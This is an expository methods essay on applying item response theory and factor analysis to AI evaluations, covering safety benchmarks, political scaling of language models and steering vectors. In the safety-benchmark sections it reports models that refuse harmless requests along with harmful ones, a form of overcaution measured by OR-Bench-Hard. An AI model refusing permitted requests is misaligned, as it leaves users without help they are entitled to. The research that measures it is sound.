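AIC and BIC can favor different models for the same table. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks. One of them, AdvBench, consists of 520 harmful requests, so the two-parameter model has about 520 more parameters than the Rasch model, one discrimination per request. Twice the gain in log-likelihood, calculated from the published AIC difference, is about 2,045. AIC's penalty is 2 per extra parameter, or 1,040 in total, so it favors the two-parameter model by 1,005. BIC's penalty, with about 170 language models as the observations, is 5.15 per extra parameter, so it favors the Rasch model by 632.

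Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reject equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks with likelihood-ratio tests. AIC was also lower for the two-parameter model on all eight, but BIC was lower for the Rasch model on seven. They kept the two-parameter model because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. This spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because estimates from only 170 respondents would vary a good deal even if the true values were equal. The likelihood-ratio test's usual reference distribution also assumes many more respondents than parameters. The improvements in fit are so large that equal discrimination is still hard to believe, but there are probably too few respondents to measure most of the individual discriminations well.

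They also tried a guessing parameter, which lowered AIC only for HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. They suspect that a lenient judge passes some replies there regardless of the model's position.

### Predicting hidden answers

Held-out log-loss needs no penalty for each parameter. Researchers average the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gave to each of the respondent's hidden answers. A model that gives every answer a 50 percent chance scores 0.69. A score of 0.26 means that the actual answers had a typical predicted probability of 77 percent.

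Researchers can hide single cells or whole rows. If they hide cells, a respondent's remaining answers determine its position, and the score measures how well the statistical model predicts the hidden answers. If they hide a whole row, they have no answers to determine the respondent's position, so they average over all the positions it could have. The score then shows whether the items' curves also hold for new respondents.

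Near-copies can spoil both versions of the test. If one release of an assistant is in the fitting data and another from the same family is in the hidden data, a dimension that only distinguishes that family will still improve the score. Hiding a whole family at a time would be a harder test.

### Patterns that one scale leaves behind

Researchers can test local independence by subtracting the predicted probabilities from the table of verdicts and correlating the residuals between documents. The residuals should be uncorrelated if local independence holds. If they correlate across a whole group of documents on one topic, there is probably another dimension.

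Factor analysis works on the correlations themselves and tries to reproduce them from a few underlying factors. Its misfit statistic, χ² (chi-square), should be about as large as the degrees of freedom, df, if the factor model is right. Here df is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. Two common measures build on the difference between them:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

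CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where N is the number of respondents, and χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline model in which nothing correlates. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is near 0 for a good model, and by convention a value below 0.06 counts as a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) is near 1 for a good model, and the usual standard is 0.95.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, counts factors by comparing the data's eigenvalues with those of random data. An eigenvalue of a correlation matrix shows how much variation one component accounts for, and the average eigenvalue is 1. Researchers generate many random tables of the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. The comparison matters most when there are few respondents. If 30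 models accepted or rejected 500 documents at random, the largest eigenvalue would be about 26, so a component that covers 5 percent of the variation in a table of that size could be noise.

Random data is a good comparison for deciding whether a table has any structure. It is less suitable for deciding whether there is more than one dimension, because yes-or-no answers can produce a second component even when only one dimension underlies them, as Ali's simulations with a single skill showed. Answers simulated from a fitted one-dimensional model are a fairer comparison.

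### Stability and unusual respondents

A model can fit well and still give unstable estimates. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their language models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten splits, only 28 percent remained on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench. An item that happens to divide a small sample perfectly gets a very large estimated discrimination, so the top 25 are mostly items whose estimates were inflated by chance.

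They then added priors that pull extreme discriminations and intercepts toward ordinary values. Retention rose to 68 percent on AdvBench and 76 percent on HarmBench. Each half had around 85 language models, so a study with 30 would do worse. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the error takes four times as many respondents.

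Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a single row is at the respondent's estimated position. Suppose the chances of accepting four documents at some position are 90, 70, 30 and 10 percent. The probability of accepting only the first two is 0.40, and that of accepting only the last two is 0.0009. The Rasch model would still give both rows the same position. The common statistic l_z takes the log-probability of the observed row, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation, so a strongly negative value marks an odd row. If many respondents are odd in the same way, another dimension is likely, but a single odd row may come from a faulty prompt.

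Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit by using prompts to make language models unusually cautious. The statistic flagged most of the altered rows when the extra caution applied to only some requests, but it usually missed models that were more cautious throughout, because their rows looked like those of ordinary but stricter models. Good person fit therefore doesn't show that a model answered as it normally would.

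### Eight safety benchmarks

The full study covers 192 language models and 5,255 items. Each model replied once to each item at temperature zero, and the benchmark's prescribed method scored the reply as a pass or a fail. After removing items with no valid answers or no variation, the researchers had 5,067 left. To count the dimensions, they used the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining item.

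| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
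| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

To get the factors in the last column, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated each model's position on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the resulting table of 134 rows and eight columns. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32, which corresponds to a χ² of roughly 290 when about 20 would be expected if one factor were enough. Two factors explained 69 percent, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77 percent, with a CFI of 0.97. RMSEA never fell below 0.06, which is a known problem with so few variables.

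Parallel analysis retained three factors in the version that matches the researchers' method of factor analysis and two in the version based on principal components. The researchers use three but regard only "at least two" as well established. This caution seems right, because the third factor adds only 8 percentage points to the variance explained, while each of the eight benchmarks makes up 12.5 percent of the total variance.

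The first factor reflects refusal strictness. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. Because of these negative correlations, averaging the three raw scores would cancel part of the pattern they share. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness.

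The third factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that score replies by searching for set phrases. AdvBench tests refusals of harmful requests, so we might otherwise expect it to group with HarmBench. Rescoring the AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies with a language-model judge would help settle this.

The two-step method assumes that each benchmark measures one thing. To check this, the researchers also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to the items, without specifying which benchmark each item came from. They used five-fold cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the language models at a time.

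| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood (higher is better) | Gain from the last dimension | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 14,718 | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | about 2,290 | 582,976 |

BIC is lowest with two dimensions, but AIC falls with every added dimension. The held-out score also keeps improving, though more slowly after three. A parallel analysis of the items gave 22 components, which the researchers treat as an upper bound because the method overcounts when there are far more items than respondents.

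The BIC result depends on what counts as an observation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set n, the number of observations, to the number of language models, which is standard for this kind of fit. With the same likelihoods, BIC would be lowest for three dimensions if n were between about 19 and 87, for two between 88 and about 1,200, and for one above that. Counting each of the roughly 677,000 answers as an observation would therefore favor a single dimension, even though a second clearly improves predictions for new models.

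The researchers also built a 25-item test for each of the three factors and tried the tests on held-out models. The tests reproduced the models' order with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot only for truthfulness.

### Is there a single refusal scale within HarmBench?

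Stewart and colleagues counted the dimensions within one benchmark and checked for differences between developers. They took their data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets might measure this, but on three the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth was HarmBench, where the 81 language models passed 67 percent of the 398 usable items.

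Two language models had rated every reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top rating. The items include 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid 20 percent of the answers at random, repeated this five times, and compared statistical models by their average log-loss on the hidden answers.

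| Statistical model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, unlabeled dimensions | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, direct, contextual and copyright requests | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, seven topics of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

In the unlabeled versions, every item could depend on every dimension. In the last two rows, the researchers assigned each item to one dimension in advance and allowed the dimensions to correlate.

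The score of 0.470 overstates the case against one dimension. On the answers used for fitting, the best two-parameter fit can't be worse than the best Rasch fit. But the published AIC values imply an average log-loss on those answers of about 0.47 for the two-parameter model and 0.31 for the Rasch model. Something in the fitting procedure, perhaps the priors, must have kept the two-parameter model from reaching its best fit.

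Stewart and colleagues instead base their main comparison on the three-parameter model, which has one dimension. Its log-loss is 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the model with three named dimensions, which raises the typical probability of the actual answer from 72 to 77 percent. The three-dimensional model did better in all five splits, and in each split the worst of its twenty random starts beat the best of twenty for the one-dimensional model. With equal discriminations throughout, three named dimensions still reduced log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. This is good evidence that these answers need more than one scale.

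The evidence is much weaker on the number of dimensions. Three and seven named dimensions predict almost equally well, and the researchers prefer three because AIC and BIC are lower. Scores were also flat from two to ten unlabeled dimensions, but that may not mean two are enough, because the program apparently made little use of the additional ones. More dimensions should allow a closer fit to the training answers, yet the AIC values imply that log-loss on those answers stayed between 0.24 and 0.25.

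The researchers used variational inference, a fast approximate method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. It found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there are few AI models or when abilities don't follow a normal distribution. Refitting the HarmBench data with a slower method would show whether the flat scores come from the data or from the software.

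The copyright items explain much of the separation. Positions on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright positions correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a language model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text, so a pass may have little to do with a willingness to refuse.

They therefore repeated the test without copyright items. Separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests gave a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for one dimension, and all five splits again favored two dimensions. The gain of 0.015 is about a quarter of the gain in the main comparison. A small second dimension seems to remain, but the researchers don't claim it is a separate disposition. Contextual requests also differ from direct ones in form, which alone might affect the answers.

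### Why the number is harder to settle

Researchers need only one reliable pattern that a single scale can't explain to reject a one-dimensional model, but to count the dimensions they have to distinguish each additional one from noise, and later dimensions usually account for less of the variation in judgments. Strongly correlated dimensions are especially hard to separate because few respondents are high on one and low on the other.

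In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) measured how much this matters in a small sample. They analyzed the answers of 29 language models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in eight subject areas. With so few models, they couldn't run a valid factor analysis based on the subjects, so they calculated four simpler statistics and compared them with values from simulated data in which a single ability determined every answer.

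Three of the four statistics were consistent with a single ability. For example, the leftover correlations averaged −0.462 between questions in the same subject and −0.466 between questions in different subjects. These averages were nearly equal, as expected with a single ability, and were negative only because the two quantities in the subtraction were on different scales. The fourth statistic was evidence against a single ability. The median rank correlation between accuracy in one subject and accuracy in another was 0.43, and only 0.6 percent of the one-ability simulations gave a value that low.

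They then simulated data with two or three abilities. When the abilities correlated at 0.8, the most sensitive statistic detected them in 79 percent of the simulations. At 0.9, it detected them in only about a third. If tolerance of cameras and tolerance of reading private messages correlated at 0.9 among 29 assistants, a study of this size would probably miss the distinction. These statistics also test only for dimensions that follow the subject labels, so they would miss one that cuts across subjects.

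The number of factors in general benchmark scores is uncertain too. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis allowed up to three. The researchers used three, although using two, or more than three, sometimes gave better predictions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used five factors for a different set of scores, and a sixth was only slightly above the level of random data.

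The choice of items also affects the count. Takayama and Shimizu analyzed each subject of the MMLU test separately, using records from more than 6,500 language-model entries. In high school psychology, the first component accounted for 64 percent of the variation and was almost 13 times as large as the second. In high school mathematics, it accounted for 21 percent and was less than twice as large. Psychology looks much closer to one-dimensional, but much of the remaining variation in mathematics may be noise rather than further dimensions, because 121 of its 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. In a study of values, documents that hardly separate the models could weaken the first component in the same way.

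A different sample of AI models can change the number of dimensions even if the items stay the same. Among the 134 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so one factor covered both tendencies. If several developers trained models to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, the two tendencies could become separate dimensions. In their online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers warn that future models and new settings will need their own calibration.

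### From requests to documents

In both safety studies, the items are requests or questions. The language model writes a reply, and a separate judge scores the reply 0 or 1. When a model accepts or rejects a document, its own verdict goes into the table, so applying the studies' results to document judgments is an inference.

The method used to score replies can add a lot of noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8 percent of items for Do-Not-Answer, which uses a classifier, and 25 percent for TruthfulQA, which compares the wording of answers. Direct verdicts on documents avoid this error, though a model's preference for "yes" or for the first option can still create a dimension. Developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and differences in that training may produce a stronger refusal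 dimension than any found in verdicts on tax bills or grant applications.

The tests require only a table of yes-or-no answers, so researchers can apply them to judgments on documents without changing the mathematics. Before collecting any judgments, researchers can simulate tables with their planned numbers of models and documents, giving the models two values that correlate at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. If their test rarely detects the second value when the correlation is 0.7, they need more models or better documents before they can trust a one-dimensional result.

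## Naming the dimensions with the help of known positions

Suppose 40 models judge 200 documents about policing and privacy, and the tests support two dimensions. The software returns two positions for every model and two discriminations for every document, but the output doesn't show whether either dimension concerns surveillance, privacy or something else, because the input table contains only zeros and ones. Researchers have to name the dimensions from what the documents say or from what they already know about some of the respondents.

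### Why the axes have no names

Rotating the whole map doesn't change any predictions, as *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) also shows for votes. For example, a legislator at (1, 0) and a bill with discriminations (2, 1) give a total of 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2. If we rotate the map by 90 degrees, the legislator moves to (0, 1) and the bill's discriminations become (−1, 2), but the total is still 2. Differences between legislators that lay along the first axis now lie along the second.

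Several maps of the same points can determine how to rotate the axes. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) explains this for INDSCAL, a scaling method from 1970. INDSCAL assumes that everyone uses the same axes but weights them differently, so one person's map is a stretched version of another's. Rotating the axes would break that pattern. A study of language models could replace the people with roles. If models differ more over privacy when they answer as judges than as legislators, the judges' map is stretched along the privacy direction, which identifies that direction as an axis.

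Even then, the axis has no name. Its direction is also arbitrary, but this matters less. *Multi-study factor regression model* (2023), which applies factor analysis to nutrition, points out that only the contrast between positive and negative signs matters for naming. If station cameras and a ban on them have opposite signs, the axis gets the same name whichever is positive.

### Reading the documents

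The usual way to name an axis is to read the documents with the highest discrimination on it. Suppose these are proposals for face recognition at stadiums, number-plate readers and access to phone records, while a proposal to delete police recordings after 30 days has a strongly negative discrimination. Both "tolerance of surveillance" and "support for police powers" fit all four.

Documents that fit only one of the two names would help to choose between them, while more documents that fit both would not. Examples are a shop's use of face recognition, which involves no police, and longer detention without charge, which involves no surveillance. If the face recognition document has a high discrimination and the detention document doesn't, surveillance is the better name. Documents with a discrimination near zero are also worth reading, because a good name should explain why they don't belong.

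With few respondents, chance partly determines which documents top the list, as the split-half test on AdvBench showed. A reader can still find a theme in them, because almost any handful of policy documents has something in common.

### Testing a name on other documents

Researchers could guard against this by writing the name from some documents and testing it on others:

1. Split the documents into two halves, keeping near-copies together.
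2. Estimate the models' positions from the first half only, read its most discriminating documents, and write down a name with a one-sentence definition.
3. Give the definition and the second half to people who haven't seen any verdicts. For each document, they predict whether models high on the dimension will accept it more often or less often than other models.
4. Hold the positions fixed, estimate the discriminations in the second half, and compare their signs with the predictions.

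Suppose the second half has 40 documents with clear discriminations, 20 positive and 20 negative, and the raters get 28 signs right. Someone guessing at random would do that well less than 1 percent of the time. But if other raters get 27 right using "support for police powers", the test hasn't shown which name is better, so rival names should go through the same procedure. One of them should be "says yes to everything", which predicts a positive sign for every document and gets 20 right. If nearly all the documents had positive discriminations, that name would get nearly every sign right.

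A name that passes this test describes which documents the models treat alike, but it might describe a safety rule or a habit that training produced rather than a value in the stronger, causal sense.

### Models among legislators, justices and voters

The other approach is to add respondents whose positions are already known. If a civil liberties group and a police union have published positions on the same bills and fall at opposite ends of an axis, we have some reason to connect that axis with surveillance or policing. Aldahoul and colleagues did this on a large scale with American politics, using 43 models, though each analysis left out a few of them.

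| | Legislators | Justices | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,221 bills and resolutions | 1,749 Supreme Court cases | 46 survey questions |
| People | 1,327 | 16 | about 60,000 |
| Models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Method | W-NOMINATE, two dimensions | Item response model, one dimension | First principal component |
| Models' share of the rows | 3% | 71% | under 0.1% |

W-NOMINATE is a version of the procedure that Poole and Rosenthal developed for Congress. On its first axis, Democrats lie mostly on the left and Republicans on the right, with little overlap, so their known positions are a convincing basis for naming the axis. The models spread over nearly the whole interval between the parties.

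For the court, the researchers fixed the direction by making Antonin Scalia the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg the liberal one. Every model landed to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Naming this axis requires more care because it may partly reflect how the models differ from one another. The models supply most of the rows, and 305 of the cases have no recorded votes by individual justices. The justices' own positions are mostly plausible, with the liberal bloc at one end and Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito at the other. But Kennedy, for years the court's swing vote, comes out as more conservative than Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, which most observers of the court would not expect.

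Counting agreements directly also makes the models look less partisan than the scale does. Most models agreed with justices appointed by Democrats and by Republicans at similar rates, partly because many decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

In the survey analysis, the first principal component explains 32 percent of the variation in the answers. That is a lot for one component, since each of the 46 questions accounts for about 2 percent on average, but it leaves two thirds unexplained. Strong Republicans average about +4.2 on this component, and strong Democrats average about −3. Every model is on the Democratic side, and some are well beyond the average strong Democrat.

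### The same model in different roles

GLM 5 Turbo is one of the most conservative models when it votes as a member of the House, and one of the most liberal when it answers as a voter. As a judge, it is among the models nearest the center, which puts it toward the conservative end of the models in that role. Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal models as a legislator and among the most conservative as a voter. A name such as "liberal model" therefore needs to include the role.

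But the texts change along with the role. The legislators judge bills, the judges judge cases and the voters answer survey questions, so the texts could be causing the reversal. Aldahoul and colleagues report that models respond fairly consistently to the survey but inconsistently to bills and cases, where the text seldom makes the partisan direction obvious. To isolate the effect of the role, a researcher would have to give the same texts to the same model in all three roles.

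GLM 5 Turbo's position as a voter is also uncertain. When the researchers reworded the voter prompt, only 19 percent of the questions on average had a usable answer under both wordings. When they removed the word "pretend", none did. The model's scores on individual issues are also extreme. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, it scores −1.23 on government spending and −0.90 on healthcare, but 1.26 on abortion and 1.92 on immigration. The treatment of unanswered questions may partly explain these scores. If they are real, describing the model as one of the most liberal is misleading, because it is to the right of the average strong Republican on abortion and immigration.

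Phi 3.5 MoE is a somewhat better example, because 89 percent of the questions had usable answers under both wordings. I think the reversals are good evidence that a position doesn't automatically carry over from one setting to another, but weak evidence about how much of the change the role itself caused.

The choice of statistical method can also reverse a model's position. Llama 3.2 1B is among the most liberal models on the W-NOMINATE map, but among the most Republican-leaning when the researchers calculate how often each model agrees with each party's members in the 118th Congress. Its votes on bills depended heavily on the order of the options, so neither position is very reliable.

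### The second congressional axis

Aldahoul and colleagues describe the vertical axis of the congressional map inconsistently. They associate it with civil rights and social justice. They write that its positive end represents conservative attitudes and has many more Republicans, while Democrats dominate the far negative end. But they place most models both "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the Democratic median. If the positive end is conservative, models above the Republicans are more conservative than the Republicans and can't also be more liberal than the median Democrat.

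The figure's heading labels the models liberal on civil rights, so "above" may be a mistake, or the sign of the axis may have changed between drafts. Comparing the plotted coordinates with the votes of a few well-known legislators would show which end of the axis is liberal. Until someone checks this, the claim that models are more liberal than most Democrats on civil rights isn't reliable enough to repeat.

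The name is also open to question, because it is the usual interpretation of the second dimension in Congress and the researchers did not derive it from these 1,221 bills. Reading the bills that discriminate most on that axis would test whether the name fits. If the models really do lie outside the range of both parties, the axis might partly separate language models from legislators, and a name taken from disputes between legislators could be wrong for the models.

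### Learning an axis from party votes

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, name their dimensions before the analysis begins. They use the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right. The other, known as GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. They learn a formula that relates parties' votes to these ratings, then apply it to the votes of language models.

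The dataset contains 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. The language models were given only the clauses that propose an action, because the rest of a motion often argues for it. The prompt assigned them no role and told them to vote for or against, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions. The study tested eight general models, all small or fairly old by now, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, along with one Norwegian and one Spanish model.

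The formula comes from partial least squares, which finds the combination of votes that varies most closely with the expert ratings, whereas principal component analysis finds the combination that varies most, whatever it is about. The invented example below has four parties and three motions.

| | Expert rating (0 = left, 10 = right) | Raise the minimum wage | Build a bridge | Cut immigration by half |
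|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 2 | for | for | against |
| Party 2 | 4 | for | against | against |
| Party 3 | 6 | against | against | against |
| Party 4 | 8 | against | for | for |

We code "for" as 1 and "against" as −1. In the simplest version, the weight of a motion is the covariance between its votes and the ratings. This gives −2 for the minimum wage, 0 for the bridge and 1.5 for immigration. We then multiply each party's votes by the weights, add up the products, and fit a straight line from these totals to the ratings. The fitted ratings are 3.0, 3.0, 5.9 and 8.1, fairly close to the real ones.

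Suppose a language model votes for the higher minimum wage and for the cut in immigration, a combination no party holds. The formula puts the model at 5.2, near the middle, although each of its votes matches a party at one end of the scale. The bridge has no effect on the result, so two models could disagree about every bridge and still get the same position.

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. They recovered between 81 and 97 percent of the variation in the ratings. This is good evidence that the mapping works for parties, but not that it works for language models, which have no expert ratings to check the predictions against.

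In Norway, the language models were close to the progressive parties. In Spain, they formed a diagonal line between the moderate left and the center. The Dutch results are harder to interpret. The models agreed most often with left-wing parties, including GL-PvdA, the alliance of greens and social democrats, and least often with the far-right PVV and FvD. But on the cultural scale they scored around 5 to 6, near moderate or mildly traditional parties, while GL-PvdA and other progressive parties scored around 1 to 2.

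A linear formula can produce this pattern even if a model has no moderate views. If a model copies the votes of a party at 1.5 but reverses a random quarter of them, its expected position is halfway between 1.5 and the position that coin-toss votes would get. If coin-toss votes would get 5, the model gets about 3.3. Stable votes unrelated to party lines would pull it toward the middle in the same way. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini chose between "for" and "against" with high certainty and rarely changed their answers when the prompt was reworded, so if unrelated votes moved them toward the center, those votes were probably consistent. It would then be useful to find out what the votes have in common.

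Chen and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, which gave similar placements. This similarity doesn't resolve the concern, because both methods build their weights from the parties' votes and leave out any pattern that can't be formed by combining those votes.

A simple control would run two artificial voters through the formula, one that votes at random and one that always votes "for". If left-wing parties support more motions than other parties, a model that approves everything will look left-wing. The control would show how far a response tendency alone can shift a model's position, and whether the diagonal line in Spain might come from differences in how often the models vote "for".

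### Do votes mean the same for models as for parties?

Applying the formula to language models assumes that a vote is the same kind of evidence about a model as about a party. Parties have reasons for voting that a model reading a few clauses doesn't have. A governing party may reject a motion it likes because the coalition agreement requires it to, and an opposition party may support one mainly to embarrass the government. The formula's weights are fitted to party votes, so a motion's weight reflects coalition discipline if that discipline explains how the parties voted. A model's vote on the same motion may reflect only whether the proposal sounds reasonable.

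In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each motion's text the same but varied which party they told the models had proposed it. Support often fell when the named party was on the right, especially for GPT-4o mini. Parties know who proposed a motion when they vote on it, but the models in the main experiment didn't, so the two groups were judging somewhat different things. Tests for differential item functioning can find individual motions where this matters, provided enough of the other motions work in the same way for both groups.

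Political scientists ran into the same problem with people. Even if voters' opinions correlate with those of their representatives, the two may not be close together, because every representative could be far to the right of their voters. The usual solution was joint scaling, which puts both groups' answers to the same questions in one table. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, argue that this isn't enough to make the positions comparable. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, shows that the results are sensitive to modeling assumptions and the choice of data. Voters and politicians at least live in the same country and argue about the same issues, so it would be surprising if language models were easier to place.

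### What a borrowed axis can hide

An axis estimated from human positions describes what humans disagree about, so it can miss disagreements among language models. Suppose models divide sharply over proposals that use biometric data, while legislators treat those proposals like any other police bill. Two models that disagree on every biometric proposal could then end up at the same point on an axis estimated from legislators. In the survey analysis of Aldahoul and colleagues, models make up fewer than one row in a thousand, so a disagreement found only among models has almost no influence on the first component. In the parliamentary study, such a disagreement has no influence because the researchers fit the formula to parties alone.

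The middle of a borrowed axis is therefore ambiguous. It may contain moderates, respondents with strong views that cancel out, and respondents whose answers have nothing to do with the axis. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after training as assistants. On the 2022 survey, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B was close to the center, and training moved it 3.4 points toward the strong Democrats. Falcon 3 moved 2.9 points and Llama 3.1 70B moved 1.0. Anchoring has the advantage of keeping the axis fixed, so these shifts are easy to compare. But the base version of Qwen gave the conservative answer to 46 percent of the questions, close to the rate expected from random choice. Its answers were fairly stable when the options were reordered, so they weren't just noise. They may still have had little to do with left and right, in which case training gave the model a position on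 this axis that it didn't have before.

Votes on bills and court cases raise the same doubt. We can use the variance of the votes to work out how often a typical respondent sides with one party. The median legislator votes with the majority of their own party about 95 percent of the time, while the median model sides with the party it favors on about 79 percent of bills and 55 percent of court cases. Even an accurate left-right position therefore predicts little about how a typical model will vote on a case.

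A researcher can check for a hidden dimension by fitting a scale to the models alone and comparing it with the one borrowed from humans. If the human scale predicts the models' held-out verdicts nearly as well as their own scale does, the borrowed name probably fits. If it does much worse, the models differ in some way that the name leaves out. *Towards a General Methodology of Bridging Ideological Spaces* (2020) supports starting from separate scales because joint scaling ignores structural differences between groups. It estimates each group's space separately and then looks for a transformation from one to the other.

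Meisels and colleagues take positions from several sources, such as roll calls and campaign platforms, and find the map that best preserves the distances in all of them. They then split each source's positions into a part that the common map explains and a remainder specific to that source. A researcher can use the same arithmetic to measure how much of the models' positions a human scale leaves unexplained. If the models' positions on their own scale correlate at 0.6 with their positions on the human scale, the human scale accounts for 36 percent of the variation. Some of the remaining 64 percent is estimation error. To find out whether the rest has a meaning, the researcher can look for the documents that separate models with a high remainder from models with a low one, and test any proposed name on held-out documents.

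*Multi-study factor regression model* also estimates shared and group-specific dimensions together, using separate studies of diet. The method needs extra constraints because the data don't fully determine which variation is shared and which belongs to one group. With 40 AI models and a thousand legislators, I expect that division to be especially uncertain for the AI models, so it seems better to fit them separately first and add the human positions afterward.

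## Comparing the dimensions with the model's internal representations

Reading the documents and adding known respondents both test a dimension without examining the model's internals. If a developer has published a model's parameters, researchers can also examine what the model computes while it reads a document. If a dimension named "tolerance of surveillance" reflects something the models represent internally, their internal activity should contain a matching signal, and changing that signal should change their verdicts.

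### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every word or word fragment has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use and modify. The list has about 4,000 numbers in a typical model with 7 billion parameters. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, and texts that express a concept more strongly have activations further along its direction.

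Researchers usually find a direction using contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In one pair from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), both inputs offer a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, but one ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer. Subtracting the average activation for one side of the pairs from the average for the other gives a difference-in-means direction.

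Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 3) for texts that favor surveillance and (1, −1) for their matched counterparts. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A new text with activation (5, 0) has a score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along this direction.

A linear probe is a formula trained to use activations to tell the two sides apart, and its weights also form a direction. A third method subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tried all three methods on the same moral sentences, with about 32 pairs per concept. The probe and difference-in-means directions had a cosine of around 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The principal component explained only 8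 to 11 percent of the variation and separated the sentences poorly.

### Changing the activity

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also test whether changing the activation changes the verdict. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model processes the text. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the text at (5, 0) raises its score from 3 to 5. In ablation, they subtract the text's component along the direction, which lowers its score to 0. If the verdict changes, and equally large changes along random directions do not change it, the direction probably influences the verdict.

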